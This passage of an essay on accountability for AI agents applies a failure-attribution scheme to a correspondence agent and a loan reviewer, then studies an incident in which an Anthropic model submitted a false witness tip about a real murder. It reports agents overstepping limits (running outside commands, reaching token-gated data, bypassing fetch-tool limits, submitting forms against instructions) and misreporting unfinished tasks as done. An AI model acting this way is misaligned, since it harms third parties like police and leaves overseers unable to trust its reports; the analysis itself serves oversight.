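It follows that an owner who does these things conscientiously is carrying out her prospective duty. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the paper makes easier to accept by defining the process broadly. The owner has to inspect and revise seriously, and the process includes deciding whether to use the agent at all. Even so, the premise seems too narrow. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to a stranger, the owner should ring the stranger at once and ask for its deletion, which isn't writing, inspecting or revising.

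By design, this account does not require the owner to have control at the moment of the harm. When the manuscript goes astray, the useful questions are whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected often enough for the risks involved. It is not useful to ask whether she foresaw or could have stopped that particular message, because she bought the agent so that she would not have to read every message. Like the neighbour who hit the parked car, she may have a justification (the agenda was right) or an excuse (she could not reasonably have known about a gap in it).

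Even if her agenda and inspections were faultless, she still owes an answer, for the reasons Kiener gave about the lorry driver. She had a chance to take precautions each time she revised the agenda. A student who lost supervision may ask for an explanation even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his request. In that case, she may have to tell him so and apologise.

### Who answers when it fails?

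Baum and colleagues sort failures by the stage at which they occur. Applied to the correspondence agent, their scheme gives these results:

| What failed | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A confidential draft gets out in a way that no earlier record suggested | The owner, without blame |
| The specification | The owner never told the agent to protect time for students | The owner, who may be to blame |
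| The system | The agenda was clear, but the agent did not follow it | The developer |
| The inspection, through neglect | The owner never read the records | The owner, who may be to blame |
| The inspection, through poor design | The system kept no records that she could have used | The developer |

More than one row can apply at once. The owner must then answer even if the developer has, just as the lorry driver would have to answer even if the haulage firm had. The paper predicts that too many people will owe answers rather than too few, and that somebody will have to decide whom to ask first.

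It may be difficult to tell whether the fault lies in the owner's instructions or in the system. Suppose the owner wrote "protect confidential work" and the agent forwarded a manuscript to a fellow researcher who had asked for it. The owner will say that any competent assistant would have understood, and the developer will say that she should have named the files. The developer also holds most of the evidence about how the agent interprets instructions, so the owner may be unable to prove her case. One attraction of strict liability for developers is that the researcher whose manuscript leaked could be compensated without anyone first settling who was at fault.

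The scheme covers one person who owns one or more agents. The paper does not address cases where several people share the oversight, agents negotiate with each other, or the owner is an institution.

### When nobody can oversee the system

The developer may be unable to build an agent that takes up the owner's reasons, keeps readable records and accepts revisions. Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent needs this kind of oversight and nobody can provide it, nobody should deploy the agent until somebody can. They reject the alternative of lowering the standard and asking the developer to do her best.

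They think the evidence suggests that deployed agents do not yet meet their conditions. They cite *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), which tested live agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. That is especially bad for an owner who inspects her agent's work by reading its reports.

People usually apply the consistency rule to decide how much responsibility an overseer can bear for a system beyond her control. The conclusion applies it earlier, to whether anyone should create the job, and holds that nobody should. This seems right where the harm would be serious, for example if an agent could withdraw people's medical care. It is less convincing for a system that proposes meeting times, where an occasional mistake does little harm and the owner would gladly accept it. Human secretaries also keep imperfect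 records and sometimes misreport their work, and nobody thinks employing one is wrong.

An owner can also restrict an agent rather than use it freely or not at all. Darapaneni and colleagues divide an AI system's authority into four parts: the data it may see, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. An owner who can't tell whether her agent respects confidentiality can let it read her mail but not send attachments until she is able to oversee what it sends.

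### Paperwork that controls nothing

An agenda, a schedule of inspections and a log of revisions look like control, but an organisation can produce all of them without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing Faas and colleagues (2026) on the risk that a human in the loop lends legitimacy to decisions the human never really controlled. The loan reviewer who gives 300 approvals a day is a good example.

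They reply that their account makes such an illusion easier to spot but does not prevent it. An agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a checklist, and inspecting for patterns is different from filing reports. The owner also stays answerable whether or not she has completed the forms.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because being answerable gives an owner as good a reason to keep impressive records as to take care. Extensive records may help her answer fluently after a disaster, and people who hear her may wrongly conclude that she was in control.

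The definition of tracking suggests a better test, which is to change the agenda and see whether the agent's replies change. The owner could tell the agent to put students ahead of journalists, send it a few trial requests and compare its replies with last week's. If nothing has changed, the agenda is not controlling the agent. She should read the replies themselves, since the agent's summary of them may be wrong. She might also check how often her inspections have led her to revise the agenda. If she has made no changes in a year, either the agenda was very good or she wasn't reading it carefully.

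The loan company can test its reviewer in a similar way by adding known errors to her work and counting how many she stops. It should tell her beforehand, and use the results to set her workload rather than to find fault with her. If she stops one in five, the company's human check mostly doesn't work.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the American AI company Anthropic, submitted false information about a real murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a page where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness and wrote that it had seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its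 Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page gave no description.

The tip was one of several incidents the company made public on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that ran commands on an outside server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The report describes the real-world impact of the known cases as "minimal".

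Anthropic controlled nearly everything that made the tip possible, although nobody there chose the murder page, wrote the tip or noticed it at the time. The company chose to run the test on live websites rather than copies. It wrote the rules, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but did not bar it from submitting forms. It also decided how soon anyone would read the results.

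Baum's scheme does not strictly cover Anthropic, which is an institution, but it still helps to classify what went wrong. The missing rule about forms was a failure of specification. The invented witness was also a failure of the system, because a competent assistant would not need a rule against lying to the police about a murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model seemed only to be producing example content. In a related test, the company told the model to stop before the last step of a form, but the model submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic was the developer, the user and the inspector, so it had nobody else to blame.

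It answered for the incidents by publishing the report, notifying each government agency concerned, briefing the White House and meeting the Philadelphia police. It also said it was changing its training, and it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, or its actions after it unexpectedly gains internet access. Whether that monitor would have caught the tip is uncertain, because the model in the website test had internet access on purpose.

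The low impact was partly luck. The notification about the tip went to a spam folder, and the police never forwarded the tip for investigation. If a detective had spent a week looking for the witness, Anthropic would have had more to answer for and might have owed compensation, but it would have been no more careless, just as a driver with unchecked brakes is no more careless when someone happens to be in the way.

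### The delay

The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic had different degrees of control over detecting the tip and reporting it. According to Novaknown, the company found the tip in its test records on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October.

During the 72 days, Anthropic couldn't report what it didn't know, but it could have looked sooner. It had begun reviewing old test records in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving the tests it considered less risky until last. That order was sensible, but letting tests on live websites continue in the meantime is harder to defend. On 30 July the company reported that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, according to news reports that Novaknown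 cites, its agents submitted 19 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic had been slow to check its other tests, much as John Park was slow to check his company's other premises after the letter about Philadelphia's rats.

The nine days were entirely under Anthropic's control. The company says it told the police as soon as it completed its technical review. A full explanation may well have needed that review, but the company could have given a warning without it, because on 28 September it knew enough to end the automated test. It could have called the police that afternoon to say that a tip in their records was false and that details would follow. The police had an open murder case, and until somebody told them, they could not know that they shouldn't act on the tip.

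The company may be easier to blame for the nine days than for the tip, although the tip was the stranger event. Nobody there intended the tip, and preventing it would have taken some foresight, whereas by 28 September only a telephone call was needed.

### Before taking the job, and after

An overseer should find out what she will be able to do before she accepts responsibility. A prospective loan reviewer can ask how many files she will get and how long a proper check takes. She can also ask what kinds of mistake the system makes, how often, and whether she may reject a proposal or stop the system without anyone's permission. She should ask for a record of what she saw on screen and how long she had, so that she can explain a decision months later. The code for autonomous ships gives a master ashore much the same things.

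The reviewer should refuse if she would have no power to stop the system, or if the company admits that nobody could do the checks but wants a signature anyway. In either case, her signature would mislead the borrowers who rely on it. If she can't afford to lose the job, she may have to stay, but she can still object in writing and say which files she isn't really checking. That won't help the borrowers much unless somebody acts on it, but it will make it hard for the company to claim after a mistake that she had accepted the arrangement.

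The loan company could make the job possible without hiring anyone by having the reviewer check every refusal but only a sample of the approvals. Suppose 40 of the 300 daily proposals are refusals. At ten minutes each, they would take six hours and forty minutes, leaving some time for the sample. The system would then approve most requests on its own. Some of those approvals would be wrong, but mostly in the borrower's favour, and the company can absorb those losses far more easily than a borrower can cope with a wrongful refusal. The company should also watch for approvals that hurt borrowers, such as a postponed payment that adds a lot of interest.

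Employers also need to protect a reviewer who stops too many proposals. An employer that reprimands her for every needless delay but says nothing about the errors she misses will train her to approve nearly everything.

A developer can publish how often its system fails at the tasks it sells the system for, and how often people in realistic conditions catch the failures. It can give an agent few permissions at first, so that customers have to decide to add more. When it tests a model on live systems, it can name a person to read the records the next morning, with the authority to halt the test and to call anyone the model has affected without waiting for the full report.
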